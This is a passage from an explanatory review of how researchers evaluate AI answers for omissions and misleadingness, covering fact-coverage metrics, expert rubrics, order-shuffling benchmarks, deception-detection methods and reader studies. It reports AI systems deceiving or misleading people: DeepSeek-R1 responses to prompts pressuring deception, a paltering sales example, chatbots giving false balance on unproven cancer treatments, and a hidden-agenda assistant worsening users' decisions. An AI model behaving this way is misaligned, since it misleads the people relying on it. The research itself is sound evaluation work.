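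The most elaborate method splits the answer and the texts into atomic claims, drops the irrelevant ones, and uses a model to classify which claims imply which others (natural language inference, or NLI). A claim from the texts counts as covered if something in the answer implies it. The method can also find the smallest set of additions that would complete the answer. If both "screening finds some harmless disease" and "screening finds 30 harmless cases per 1,000 people" were missing, adding the second would be enough, because it implies the first. But the number of comparisons grows quickly, with 10 claims in the answer and 50 in the texts requiring 3,450. The model also classifies each pair without its context.

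A second method turns the texts into questions, answers each question once from the texts and once from the answer under test, and compares the results. The third, called end-to-end, gives a model the texts and the answer together and asks it what the answer leaves out.

Dejl and colleagues tested the methods on conflicting texts paired with answers known to reflect only some of them. The simplest method, end-to-end scoring, did surprisingly well. With the best model for each method, end-to-end scores were consistent with the known gaps 85% of the time, compared with 81% for question-based scores. They also checked 50 outputs from each method by hand and judged 88% of the end-to-end outputs fully correct, compared with 66% of the question-based ones and 48% of the NLI ones.

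However, the end-to-end method gives no record of how it matched the facts, and its accuracy varied more between models than the question-based method's did. It also sometimes reported a fact as missing when the answer had worded it differently. The question-based method shows which question an answer failed to address, so it might be the better choice for someone who has to correct the answer.

A score from either method means little by itself. When Dejl and colleagues rated models' answers to 500 questions from Reddit, gpt-oss-120b, which gave the most complete answers, scored 0.83 with one method and 0.71 with the other. Both methods also give every relevant fact equal weight. They assume the background texts are correct, so an answer can lose marks for leaving out misinformation.

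### Rubrics written by experts

Benchmarks for health advice and long research reports increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of criteria with points attached. A criterion can require a fact, as a nugget does, but it can also require an explanation, a comparison or a warning. It can also deduct points for a fault.

HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark, contains 5,000 health conversations. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests that includes it, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, which cover accuracy, completeness, communication and awareness of context. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) gives an average of about 11 criteria per conversation. A judge model decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible (*TheraAgent*, 2026).

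How an expert words a criterion determines whether it rewards mentioning a fact or using it correctly. Here are two possible criteria for the screening question:

- Mentions that screening finds disease that would never have caused harm.
- Explains that the harmless cases account for the rise in five-year survival.

Suppose an answer says, "The test is so sensitive that it even finds disease that would never have caused harm." This presents the main harm of screening as a selling point. It meets the first criterion but not the second, so a judge model that applied both flawlessly would still give a misleading sentence full marks on the first.

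Recent benchmarks check both whether an answer mentions important facts and whether it connects them. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,593 criteria for 101 research requests, with weights from −5 to 5. Its category of implicit requirements rewards mentioning what a well-informed person would expect without asking, such as side effects or costs in an explanation of a medical treatment. A separate category, synthesis, covers whether the answer connects its information "rather than merely listing facts". The best systems tested met less than 68% of the criteria on average, mainly because they missed implicit context and reasoned poorly about what they had found. Those systems date from 2025, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones.

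*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025) divides its 101 rubric items for expert reports into coverage, which is whether the required components are present and fully addressed, and quality, which is how well the report carries them out. The same items apply to all 50 tasks, so specialists also write guidance for each task on what an adequate report should contain. Without such guidance, general items can be too easy to satisfy. For example, *Dr. Bench* (2025) awards two points if a report demonstrates "logical reasoning such as cause-effect or comparison", a description that also fits the misled reader's theory about early detection.

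DeepResearch Bench II has 9,430 criteria taken from expert-written articles. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) says that a report meets a criterion only if it contains the required fact or inference, so the benchmark can test for connections that the expert article drew. ResearchQA takes its criteria partly from survey papers, and *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says they cover comparison and depth of discussion, among other things. Two benchmarks from October 2026 take different approaches to importance. *LifeSearch* (2026) has annotators weight each of its 4,014 criteria and separate "must have" from "nice to have". *RubricAtlas* (2026) uses expert reports to determine which analyses a given type of report should perform, and records which ones an AI's report completed or missed.

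### Who decides what is vital, and for which reader

The screening answer's score of 1 of 3 depends on which facts are counted as vital. The list used here suits a person deciding whether to take the test. A clinic manager planning next year's staffing would care most about follow-up tests and the number of diagnoses. If a model chose the vital facts from screening providers' web pages, it might pick the 20% cut in deaths, the survival rates and earlier detection, and the answer would score 3 of 3. An automatic list also cannot include a fact that appears in none of its sources.

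Even careful assessors make choices that others could dispute. For the question "What is the Cassini space probe?", the official TREC list, reproduced in Lin and Demner-Fushman (2005), marks the length of the mission as "vital" but the fact that three space agencies ran the project together as only "okay". Those ratings might suit a schoolchild but probably not a historian of European spaceflight.

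Models tend to label more facts as vital than people do. On the same 36 questions, Pradeep and colleagues' automatic lists had about 12 vital facts each, compared with about 9 after assessors edited them. When a list has more vital facts, an answer's score drops less for omitting the most important one.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz (2026) argues that a person should decide which facts matter before seeing any suggestions from a model. People who review a model's list tend to approve it, and if the model that writes the list resembles the one that writes the answers, the score partly measures whether the answer sounds like a language model's writing. The two models may also leave out the same facts, as the models in the study of microbes and cancer tended to do. In Dietz's prototype, an expert reads anonymous answers in random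 order and notes what matters, then a model rewords the notes and matches them to answers. This makes someone accountable for the list, but Dietz doesn't test whether the lists are better. An expert who works from the answers might also overlook a fact that none of them contains.

An evaluator could instead use the earlier test for misleading omissions, and count a fact as vital if adding it would bring a likely reader's conclusion closer to that of a well-informed person. Whether a fact is vital would then depend on both the question and the reader, so a benchmark would have to specify who is asking and might need more than one list of vital facts per question.

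*Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) found that when people chose between two chatbots' answers, their choices tended to match the nugget scores. This agreement doesn't settle which facts are vital, because a person who doesn't know about the harmless cases has no reason to prefer the answer that includes them. The study also counted okay facts and partial matches, because Vital Strict was too strict when a list was short.

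### Whether more facts bury the important one

Adding true statements never lowers coverage, so a developer can raise the score by making answers longer. If a skimming reader takes in five statements at random from an answer with eight, she has a 63% chance of seeing the death counts. Adding 20 more okay facts would reduce her chance to 18% without changing the answer's coverage of the vital facts. Real readers don't skim at random, and a good writer would put the death counts where they are hard to miss, but doing so wouldn't raise coverage.

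Most remedies limit an answer's length but not the share of it given to minor facts. TREC now caps answers at 400 words. Voorhees's formula allows an answer 100 more characters for each listed fact it contains, including those labeled "okay", so minor facts increase the allowance even though they earn no marks. Some rubrics address the problem directly, such as the one for conversational quality in *PatientAgentBench* (2026), which gives its lowest mark to responses so wordy that they obscure key information. A judge model still has to decide which information is key and whether a reader would miss it.

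### A second screening answer

The following invented answer contains all eight facts.

> With screening, five-year survival rises from 60% to 90%. Screening finds the disease earlier and cuts deaths from it by 20%. The test is quick, and many countries offer it. Some people need follow-up tests. In 30 of every 1,000 people, screening over ten years also finds disease that would never have harmed them. Per 1,000 people, 5 die of the disease without screening and 4 die of it with screening.

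This answer improves on the first. A reader who gives most weight to the last sentence will see that screening prevents one death per 1,000 people. But a reader who starts from the survival rates can interpret the other facts to fit them. She may conclude that screening saves 30% of the people it diagnoses and causes some unnecessary treatment, and see the harmless cases as a side effect unrelated to the 90% survival rate.

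The answer contains enough information to show that she is wrong. At least 30 people per 1,000 receive a diagnosis with screening, so saving 30% of them would prevent at least nine deaths, yet only one fewer person dies. To notice this, she has to combine the answer's first sentence with its last two, and nothing in the answer prompts her to do so. The answer omits the fact that the harmless cases produced the rise in survival.

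The table compares the two answers with a third, which adds the sentence "Survival rises because the harmless cases all count as survivors."

| Measure | First answer | Second answer | Second answer with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Coverage of the eight facts | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Coverage of the vital facts | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
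| Flag for a missing vital fact | Yes | No | No |
| Criterion: mentions the harmless cases | Not met | Met | Met |
| Criterion: explains survival by the harmless cases | Not met | Not met | Met |

Only the last criterion separates the second answer from the third. A criterion that deducted points for presenting the survival rates as lives saved might not help, because the reader infers that claim from the second answer, which never states it.

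The list's writer could add the explanation as a ninth fact and label it vital. The second answer would then cover 8 of 9 facts and 3 of 4 vital ones. Adding it works when the writer foresees the misreading, but an expert who has known for years why survival rates mislead may not think to write it down. Even with the longer list, an answer that opened with the death counts would score the same as one that opened with the survival rates.

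## Judging order, connections and overall impression

Checking an answer against a list of facts doesn't measure the order in which the answer presents them, or what a reader will conclude from the whole. Some methods are designed to score order and causes directly. In others, a judge model or an expert reviews the entire answer for anything that could mislead.

### MontageLie: true events in a false order

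In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) give the example of Amy, who leaves her violent partner, Mike, and then goes out with John. If a retelling puts the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence. Their benchmark, MontageLie, consists of rearrangements like this one, made from summaries of television episodes and books.

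To produce the shuffled texts, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, splits a correct summary into events in chronological order. A program shuffles the events, and the model writes them up one at a time and is told that each new event happens after the ones before it. Some of these texts may therefore state a false order, with a word such as "then", as well as implying a false cause.

The degree of shuffling is the share of pairs of events that are the wrong way round. A list of n events has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and a pair in the wrong order is called an inversion, so

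shuffle degree = inversions / (n(n − 1)/2)

Suppose a company's bad year really went like this:

1. Profits fell.
2. The board replaced the chief executive.
3. The new chief executive closed two factories.
4. The workers went on strike.

An account in the order 2, 3, 1, 4 suggests that the new chief executive damaged profits by closing factories. Events 2 and 3 come before event 1, so two of the six pairs are reversed, which gives a shuffle degree of 0.33. MontageLie has four levels of difficulty, and texts with fewer reversed pairs belong to harder levels. This account would count as "hard".

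The levels measure how similar the two orders are, not how misleading the text is. Swapping only the first two events gives a shuffle degree of 0.17 and shifts the blame to the new chief executive. In another story, swapping two unrelated events could give the same figure without misleading anyone.

The benchmark has 1,303 instances. Each contains a source document of about 4,200 words on average, a correct summary, and one lie at each level. It also contains paraphrases that retell these five texts in another style, for example with a flashback, while keeping their meaning. The paraphrases test whether an evaluator wrongly penalises a correct story for being told out of order. GPT-4o mini gave them much the same scores as the originals.

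Two people, including one author, checked 200 of the lies. Depending on the level, they judged that 96% to 100% changed the summary's meaning, 98% to 100% left the events intact, and 94% to 98% read smoothly. They did not test whether readers came to believe in a false cause.

The results use AUC, the chance that an evaluator scores a randomly chosen correct summary higher than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing gives 50%. The table compares FActScore, GPT-4o mini reading the full source and summary, and Zheng and colleagues' DoveScore.

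| Level | Shuffle degree | FActScore | GPT-4o mini, whole text | DoveScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.80–0.90 | 50.85 | 68.77 | 69.06 |
| Medium | 0.55–0.65 | 51.06 | 66.39 | 68.27 |
| Hard | 0.30–0.40 | 50.24 | 63.17 | 65.80 |
| Extreme | 0.05–0.15 | 49.65 | 58.57 | 57.87 |
| Average | | 50.45 | 64.23 | 65.25 |

FActScore did no better than guessing, as expected from its formula. Methods that check one sentence at a time averaged at most 56.63. GPT-4o mini was the best existing evaluator, but it would still prefer the lie about one time in three.

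All the models in this experiment date from 2024 or early 2025. A current model that reads the whole text may well do much better, but FActScore would not account for order with any model.

### How DoveScore adds order to the score

DoveScore separates events, such as "the board replaced the chief executive", from descriptive facts whose order doesn't matter, such as "the company makes furniture". A model checks both kinds against the source. It then lists the supported events twice, in the order the source gives them and in the order the answer gives them. The order score is 1 minus the shuffle degree between the two lists. If α is the share of the answer's facts that are events, then

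DoveScore = α × (share of events supported) × (order score) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptive facts supported)

Suppose the misleading company account also includes two true descriptive facts. Then α and the order score are both 4/6. DoveScore is 4/6 × 1 × 4/6 + 2/6 × 1, or 0.78, while factual precision is 1.0.

On MontageLie, DoveScore beat FActScore by 14.8 points with the same underlying model, and scored 8.6 points higher than the best of the other methods that check a text piece by piece. It was only one point better than asking the same model to grade the whole text, and slightly worse at the extreme level. Its main advantage over a single overall grade is that developers can use the order score to see what went wrong.

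Leaving something out can also raise a DoveScore. If the company account omitted the fall in profits, the other three events would be in the right order and the score would rise from 0.78 to 1.0. DoveScore doesn't measure emphasis either, so the hiking answer with four paragraphs about bears would get full marks. Even a correct order can suggest a false cause. Suppose the new chief executive arrived in March and a fire at a supplier cut profits in April. A chronological account that doesn't mention the fire will make her look responsible for the fall. DoveScore would not lower the screening answer's score, because that answer has no sequence of events to put in order.

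### Comparing an answer's causes with an expert's

An evaluator could score causes directly by drawing them as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and comparing the answer's arrows with an expert's. Teachers sometimes grade students' concept maps in a similar way. For the screening question, an expert might draw four arrows:

- from screening to harmless cases
- from harmless cases to a higher survival rate
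- from harmless cases to unnecessary treatment
- from screening to one death fewer per 1,000 people

The second screening answer, which had all eight facts but no explanation of the survival rate, says that screening finds harmless cases, reduces deaths and raises survival. Two of these three links are among the four in the expert's graph. Adding the sentence "Survival rises because the harmless cases all count as survivors" gives the answer four links, three of which are among the expert's four. Comparing links therefore separates two answers that got the same coverage score.

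The result depends on how the evaluator treats shortcuts. The arrow from screening to higher survival isn't in the expert's graph, but it isn't false, because screening raises survival through the harmless cases. If the evaluator accepts shortcuts, all the arrows in both answers are correct, and the answers differ only in how many of the expert's arrows they cover.

A graph of the text also contains only the links stated in the text. The reader mistakenly linked early treatment to 30 extra survivors in every 100 people, but neither answer contains that link. To find it, an evaluator would have to graph what readers conclude.

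Checking whether an answer's conclusion follows from its facts has a similar limit. The check would catch GPT-5's "yes" about the shoulder operation, because GPT-5 had itself written that there were no randomised trials. It might pass the battery answer if that answer concluded that the lights would stay on for a day, because 10 kilowatt-hours does last a day if the house uses 10 kilowatt-hours a day. The evaluator could run the check twice, once with the facts in the answer and once with everything an expert considers relevant. A conclusion that follows from the first set but not from the second depends on an omission. If the answer leaves the conclusion to the reader, someone has to predict what she will conclude before the check can be run.

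### Auditing an answer against the facts available

*DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) starts from the facts the model had when it wrote its answer, so it can detect omissions. It applies information manipulation theory, an account of deception built on Grice's four maxims, in three steps.

1. A judge model splits the information in the prompt into single facts and weights each one 1, 2 (supporting) or 3 (decisive).
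2. For each fact, it scores how far the answer manipulates the quantity, quality, relation and manner of information about that fact, using the values 0, 0.33, 0.66 and 1.
3. A program averages the four scores for each fact, then takes the weighted average over all the facts to give a deception index between 0 and 1.

Suppose the home battery's capacity, the house's daily use and the need for a backup switch each have a weight of 3, and the country of manufacture has a weight of 1. An answer that omits only the switch might score 1 on quantity for that fact and 0 everywhere else. The fact's average score is then 0.25, which makes the index 3 × 0.25 / 10, or about 0.08. The omission reverses the correct advice but barely changes the index. A developer using DECOR to find such omissions would do better to read the scores for the decisive facts than to rely on the total.

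Cai and colleagues tested DECOR on 600 responses from DeepSeek-R1 to prompts that pressure a model to deceive, for example by asking a publicist to invent an illness for a celebrity. Two experts labelled 47% of the responses deceptive. With GPT-4o as the judge, DECOR reached an AUC of 93.5%, compared with 93.1% for the best rival method and 89.9% for simply asking GPT-4o whether a response was deceptive.

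Cai and colleagues also tried 14 newer judge models, and only five did better than GPT-4o. DECOR reached 97.4% with Claude Opus 4.6, 96.0% with GPT-5.4 and 94.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 91.5% with GPT-5 and 90.1% with Grok 4.2. On this test, they ran the simpler methods only with GPT-4o, so it is unclear how much the procedure and the judge each contribute to these scores.

These figures probably overstate how well DECOR would detect misleading answers made of true statements. Many of the prompts ask for fabrication, and removing the maxim of quality, which covers falsehoods, generally hurt detection more than removing any of the other three. Averaging the four scores also worked better than taking the highest. Cai and colleagues say this is because deceptive answers tend to break several maxims moderately. An answer whose only fault is a serious omission doesn't fit that pattern.

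One failure they describe is close to pure paltering. A salesperson who earns commission on Product A advises a customer with sensitive skin. The salesperson admits that Product A "isn't specifically formulated for sensitivity like Product B" and offers to compare the two, but still steers the customer towards A. The human experts called this deceptive. DECOR gave it zero on every maxim for every fact.

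Deception was harder to detect in conversations than in single responses. On 47 dialogues from another benchmark, DECOR's AUC was 65.4%. Asking a model directly whether there was deception gave 39.9%, which is worse than guessing.

### Predicting what a reader will conclude

In *RCMN*, Yi (2026) defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence supports. One example is a social media post with accurate figures for US poverty under two presidents. Readers are likely to conclude that Donald Trump's policies reduced poverty and Joe Biden's increased it, because the post includes too little about the pandemic and the temporary relief programmes.

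Yi's dataset has 2,216 public messages that fact-checkers had investigated. For each one, GPT-5.6 Sol drafted an account of what readers would probably conclude, what the evidence supports, and which of six mechanisms, if any, made the message misleading. Human annotators checked the drafts. Fabrication was the main mechanism in only 16% of the misleading cases. Unsupported inference accounted for 25%, exaggeration for 23%, and omission or selective presentation for 18%.

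Yi then gave five models each message and a short description of its context, but not the evidence. The table shows how often each model's prediction of the reader's conclusion fully matched the reference, and how well the model identified the mechanism, measured by F1 score (maximum 1).

| Model | Reader's conclusion matches | Mechanism, average F1 | Omission, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97% | 0.520 | 0.463 |
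| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 0.333 | 0.394 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 0.383 | 0.276 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 91% | 0.206 | 0.090 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84% | 0.170 | 0.275 |

The models were much better at predicting the conclusion than at naming the mechanism, but the two tasks aren't equally hard. A political message often makes its intended conclusion obvious, and a model could sometimes match the reference just by restating the message. Recognising an omission requires information that the message leaves out, and these models had to rely on their training for that. They might have done better if they had been given the evidence, as in DECOR.

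Yi also did not ask any readers what they had concluded, so the match rates measure agreement with a reference that a model drafted. Human annotators could correct the drafts, but they may have accepted a plausible conclusion that few readers would draw. Only 63 of the messages were classed as not misleading, so the dataset provides little evidence of how often a model would wrongly flag a good answer. On those 63, the models' F1 scores ranged from 0.031 to 0.393.

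Even so, predicting a conclusion is a useful step in grading. For the first screening answer, a judge model might write "Screening saves 30 people in every 100." An evaluator can compare that with the true figure of 1 in 1,000 without deciding which mechanism produced the error.

### Expert grading: the BMJ Open audit

In April 2026, BMJ Open published an audit of health answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok. Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked each chatbot 50 questions in February 2025, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. According to HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026), two experts rated 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic.

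An answer counted as problematic if a layperson who followed it without professional guidance could plausibly end up with an ineffective treatment or come to harm. This standard applies to the effect of the whole answer. A second news report (HealthDay, 2026) describes "somewhat problematic" answers as lacking full context and "highly problematic" ones as giving inaccurate or misleading information. When asked about alternatives to chemotherapy, chatbots often said the alternatives were unproven but went on to suggest acupuncture, herbal remedies and special diets. Some also directed people to clinics that offered these treatments. The researchers call this false balance. A patient could come away from such an answer thinking she had several reasonable options, even if every statement in it were true.

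BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* explains that the audit's questions resembled common health queries and familiar misinformation, and that the researchers designed them to "strain" the models towards bad advice. The researchers acknowledge that this may have overstated how common problematic answers are in ordinary use. The audit is therefore better evidence about how chatbots respond to someone who already leans towards a false belief than about health answers in general. The chatbots it tested are also well over a year out of date.

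The form of the question also mattered. Open-ended prompts, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers, while closed prompts, which often had one correct answer, produced the other nine. A list can easily create false balance by giving a remedy with no evidence the same space as one with strong evidence. These counts also suggest that short-answer tests would miss much of the problem.

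Other studies with less adversarial questions have reported both lower and similar rates. In *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, five reviewers graded 300 answers to standard questions about painful nerve damage from diabetes and judged 9.3% unsafe or potentially unsafe. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested newer systems, including ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on a wrist injury. Eight of the 44 answers contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, but none met the study's criterion for potentially harmful advice. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which 21.6% to 43.2% of answers to patients' requests for advice were problematic, depending on the chatbot.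 The studies define a bad answer differently, so the questions alone can't explain the differences between their rates.

### How far graders agree

Whole-answer grades are useful only if different graders would give similar ones. A common measure of agreement is kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The reviewers in the diabetes study reached 0.874 on safety, and Cai and colleagues' two experts reached 0.836 on deception. But the same two experts reached only 0.554 on the education prompts, where they found it hard to tell deliberate vagueness from simplification for teaching. Graders of explanatory answers would often face the same difficulty.

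Graders can also agree on most answers but disagree about which ones are bad. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, three physicians in the relevant specialty judged whether each of 100 ChatGPT answers was potentially harmful. Of the 16 answers that at least one physician flagged, 15 were flagged by only one and the other by two. Pairs of physicians gave the same verdict about 89% of the time, but they flagged so few answers that flagging at random at the same rate would also have produced about 89% agreement, so κ is almost exactly 0.

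Patients rated the flagged answers no less useful than the rest, although physicians rated them lower for usefulness and correctness. The physicians may have been overcautious, but patients would also find it hard to notice a danger an answer didn't mention. User ratings are therefore a poor substitute for expert grading here.

How much graders agree probably also depends on what they can see. Cai and colleagues' experts labelled responses to scenarios that often stated the truth and the motive for hiding it. The raters in the shopping study, who barely agreed about paltering, saw only the conversation.

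DECOR's results suggest that a judge model can reproduce experts' labels well when given the relevant facts. But a judge may also favour an answer for being long or well written. MontageLie partly controls for this, because its deceptive summaries read smoothly and contain the same events as the correct ones. A judge that went by polish would score about 50%, and the smallest models did, giving high scores to both kinds of summary. Cai and colleagues argue that going through the facts one by one makes a judge less likely to pass a deceptive answer because it is fluent. Their detection scores fell when they removed this step, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fluency.

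An evaluator can test a judge for these biases before relying on it. She could add two trivial but true statements to the screening answer and see whether its grade rises. She could then rewrite the corrected version in clumsy prose and see whether its grade falls. Neither change affects what a careful reader should conclude about the screening test.

### Is misleadingness too subjective to grade?

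The disagreements among graders support the broader objection that whether an answer misleads is a matter of opinion. Readers bring different knowledge and expectations to the same text, and a grader judging whether an answer is misleading has to imagine a particular reader. Yi accepts part of this objection, and describes the dataset's labels as evidence-based references that do not cover every possible response.

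The objection is much weaker when graders have to name a specific false belief. "This answer is misleading" is hard to check. If a grader instead writes "someone deciding whether to have the test will think that it prevents about 30 deaths per 100 people", the death counts show that the belief is false, and evaluators can find out whether readers form it by showing them the answer and asking how many deaths per 100 people the test prevents.

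Medical graders already work partly in this way. In *Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Providing Information on Pediatric Inborn Errors of Immunity*, three specialists looked for effects such as false reassurance about serious symptoms or a delay in seeking care, and confirmed a problem only if at least two flagged it. Under that rule, only one of the 16 answers flagged in the physicians' study would count. Requiring agreement makes the count more reliable, but it could miss a danger that only one specialist knew enough to notice.

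Someone still has to judge which readers to consider, which false beliefs to look for, and how many people must form one before the answer counts as misleading. Experts may be poor at choosing which false beliefs to look for. An epidemiologist who automatically asks how many people were diagnosed may never think of subtracting 60% from 90%, and so may not predict that a patient will.

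## What people understand after reading AI answers: the experiments

Experts may not foresee how a patient will misread an answer, so researchers have to show answers to readers and find out what those readers believe or can do afterwards. Readers may come to believe something false, as the reader of the screening answer did, or learn something correct but too limited to be much use. They may also misread the information they need, distrust it or fail to see that it applies to them. Most experiments so far have studied limited knowledge and unused information, and very few have studied false beliefs that come from true statements.

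### Chatbot summaries compared with web search

The largest study is Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun's *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (PNAS Nexus, October 2025), which reports seven online and laboratory experiments with 10,462 participants. Melumad and Yun proposed that people learn a topic less deeply from a chatbot's summary than from a web search, even when the core facts are the same, because they don't have to find the sources and fit them together themselves.

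*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several of the experiments. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. One group researched this with Google and the other with ChatGPT, and then everyone wrote advice for the friend. The two groups could have come across different facts, so in the second experiment all 1,979 participants typed a single query and received the same results, presented either as a series of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. The third experiment, about living a healthier lifestyle, compared Google's ordinary search with its "AI Overview" summaries.

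People who learned from summaries spent less time learning and said they had learned fewer new things. They put less thought and time into their advice and felt less ownership of it. Their advice was also shorter and more similar from person to person. Participants reported shallower knowledge even when the summaries came with live web links, so offering sources may do little if readers don't have to open them.

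infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that 1,501 evaluators, who did not know how the writers had done their research, found the advice based on chatbots less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

The blind ratings are important evidence because the reports of having learned less are only self-reports, and length and originality are indirect measures of knowledge. Bad advice can be original, such as telling a friend to plant tomatoes in deep shade. A participant who understood gardening well might also write only three short sentences, since, as Hedrih notes, the payment didn't depend on the quality of the advice. The ratings make it less likely that the shorter advice conveyed the same knowledge in fewer words. But evaluators who knew little about a subject could have mistaken length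 for quality, and none of these measures tests whether the writer could work out what to do if the garden flooded. Hedrih adds that later experiments found the same pattern with topics that mattered personally to participants, which partly answers the objection that the stakes were low.

With 1,979 people in two equal groups, a difference of about 0.09 standard deviations would be statistically significant, but few friends would notice a difference that small in the advice they got.

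How much people learn also depends on how long they spend reading. Someone who browses websites for fifteen minutes may end up knowing more than someone who reads a summary for five, even if the summary reader learned more per minute. The experiments therefore show what people tend to do with summaries more clearly than what they could learn from them. They measured how shallow people's knowledge was, and they give no reason to think that the summary readers believed anything false.

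Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) found a similar pattern in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, an earlier comparison of chatbots with search engines for student research. Language models reduced students' mental effort but compromised the depth of their research.

### Correct answers that readers did not use

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, ran one of the few experiments in which the AI's answers were always right. Each of their 304 American participants used a slider to rate 12 factual claims from 0% (certainly false) to 100% (certainly true). They could not leave the slider at 50%. They then read an AI's correct answer to a related question, such as where the 2016 Summer Olympics took place, without being told that the answers were reliable, and set the slider again.

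Participants were on the right side of the slider 63.3% of the time before seeing the AI's answers and 80.0% of the time afterwards. Wrong judgements fell from 36.7% to 20.0%, so correct answers removed fewer than half of the errors. The true figure may be slightly worse, because the researchers excluded ten people who got fewer than half of the claims right.

Some participants misread the AI's answers. Asked after each answer which side it supported, they were wrong in 9.8% of all trials. The rate was almost the same for factual claims as for the opinions also included in the study. Even if every misreading led to a wrong judgement, misreading would explain only about half of the remaining errors on factual claims. In the other half, people knew which side the answer supported but still ended up on the wrong one.

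Distrust may explain some of those cases. The researchers wrote hedged, neutral and highly confident versions of each answer. Across both kinds of task, participants moved away from the AI's position in 22.7% of trials with hedged answers and about 17.5% with each of the other two versions. This is a problem for anyone who wants models to express doubt honestly, because a caveat can push a reader away from a correct answer as well as a wrong one.

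A medical trial led by Oxford researchers, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025), found a much larger gap between the medical knowledge in the models and what users took from them. The researchers gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios and asked them what condition might be responsible and what to do, for example whether to call an ambulance or wait. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all from 2024. A control group could use any source they liked.

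| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either question. Users often left out symptoms that the model needed, and when a model suggested a relevant condition, they often didn't include it in their final answer.

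The two columns describe slightly different tasks, because the models working alone received the whole scenario, while in conversation they had only what the user told them. Part of the gap therefore comes from the models' failure to ask the right questions. Newer models may well be better at this. But if a model already identifies 95% of conditions from a full description, more medical knowledge won't make it much more helpful to users.

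### Detail persuades readers whichever side the AI takes

Wu and colleagues also varied how much detail the answers contained. A short version had one fact from one source, and a detailed version had at least two facts, two sources and two statistics. Using a regression, they estimated that the odds of a participant switching sides were about 2.4 times as high with the detailed version as with the short one, and about 2.1 times as high with a neutral tone as with a hedged one. Participants moved the slider further towards the AI's side when the tone was highly confident than when it was hedged, but they weren't significantly more likely to switch sides.

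Responding to detail isn't necessarily a mistake, because a second source is additional evidence. But the other half of the experiment suggests that people can be moved by an answer without learning from it. Participants also judged 12 opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and the AI argued for their initial view half the time and against it the other half. They agreed with the AI 50% of the time beforehand and 65.2% afterwards. This gain of 15.2 percentage points is nearly as large as the 16.7 points on factual claims, even though the side the AI took was unrelated to which view was better supported. An evaluator who measured only how far readers moved towards the AI could easily mistake persuasion for understanding.

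A misleading answer can easily include detail and citations. Citing two genuine sources for the 90% survival rate, for example, would probably make the screening answer more convincing. Wu and colleagues did not test an answer like that, but they cite two related studies. In work by Danry and colleagues, AI explanations that presented false claims as true, or true claims as false, were more persuasive than accurate explanations. In an experiment by Sabour and colleagues, people who used an assistant with a hidden agenda made more harmful decisions than people who used a neutral one. Paltering was also associated with worse choices in the shopping study described earlier. Danry's result shows that an AI's explanations can create false beliefs, but those explanations defended false conclusions. Neither Danry's experiment nor Sabour's isolates the effect of an answer made only of true statements.

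### Coding agents and the people who use them

An AI can produce better output while the person who asked for it understands less. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a web version of tic-tac-toe with a five-by-five board and two symbols placed per turn. Half used a coding agent that edited their files directly. The other half used a chatbot that could not see their code and offered only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt most of the program themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model.

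The agent group finished faster and met more of the game's requirements. Students then took a surprise 12-question quiz on their own code. Half the questions asked them to recognise what was in the code, and half asked what a piece of it was for or what would happen if someone changed it. The agent group scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower than the chatbot group. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average agent user did worse than nearly four in five chatbot users.

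Part of this difference is memory, since people recognise code they typed. But the agent users were also worse at saying what a piece of code was for. They did about as well as the chatbot users only when predicting the effect of a change. This exception matters because, on Hills's account, such predictions are one of the better signs of understanding. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved without understanding the code.

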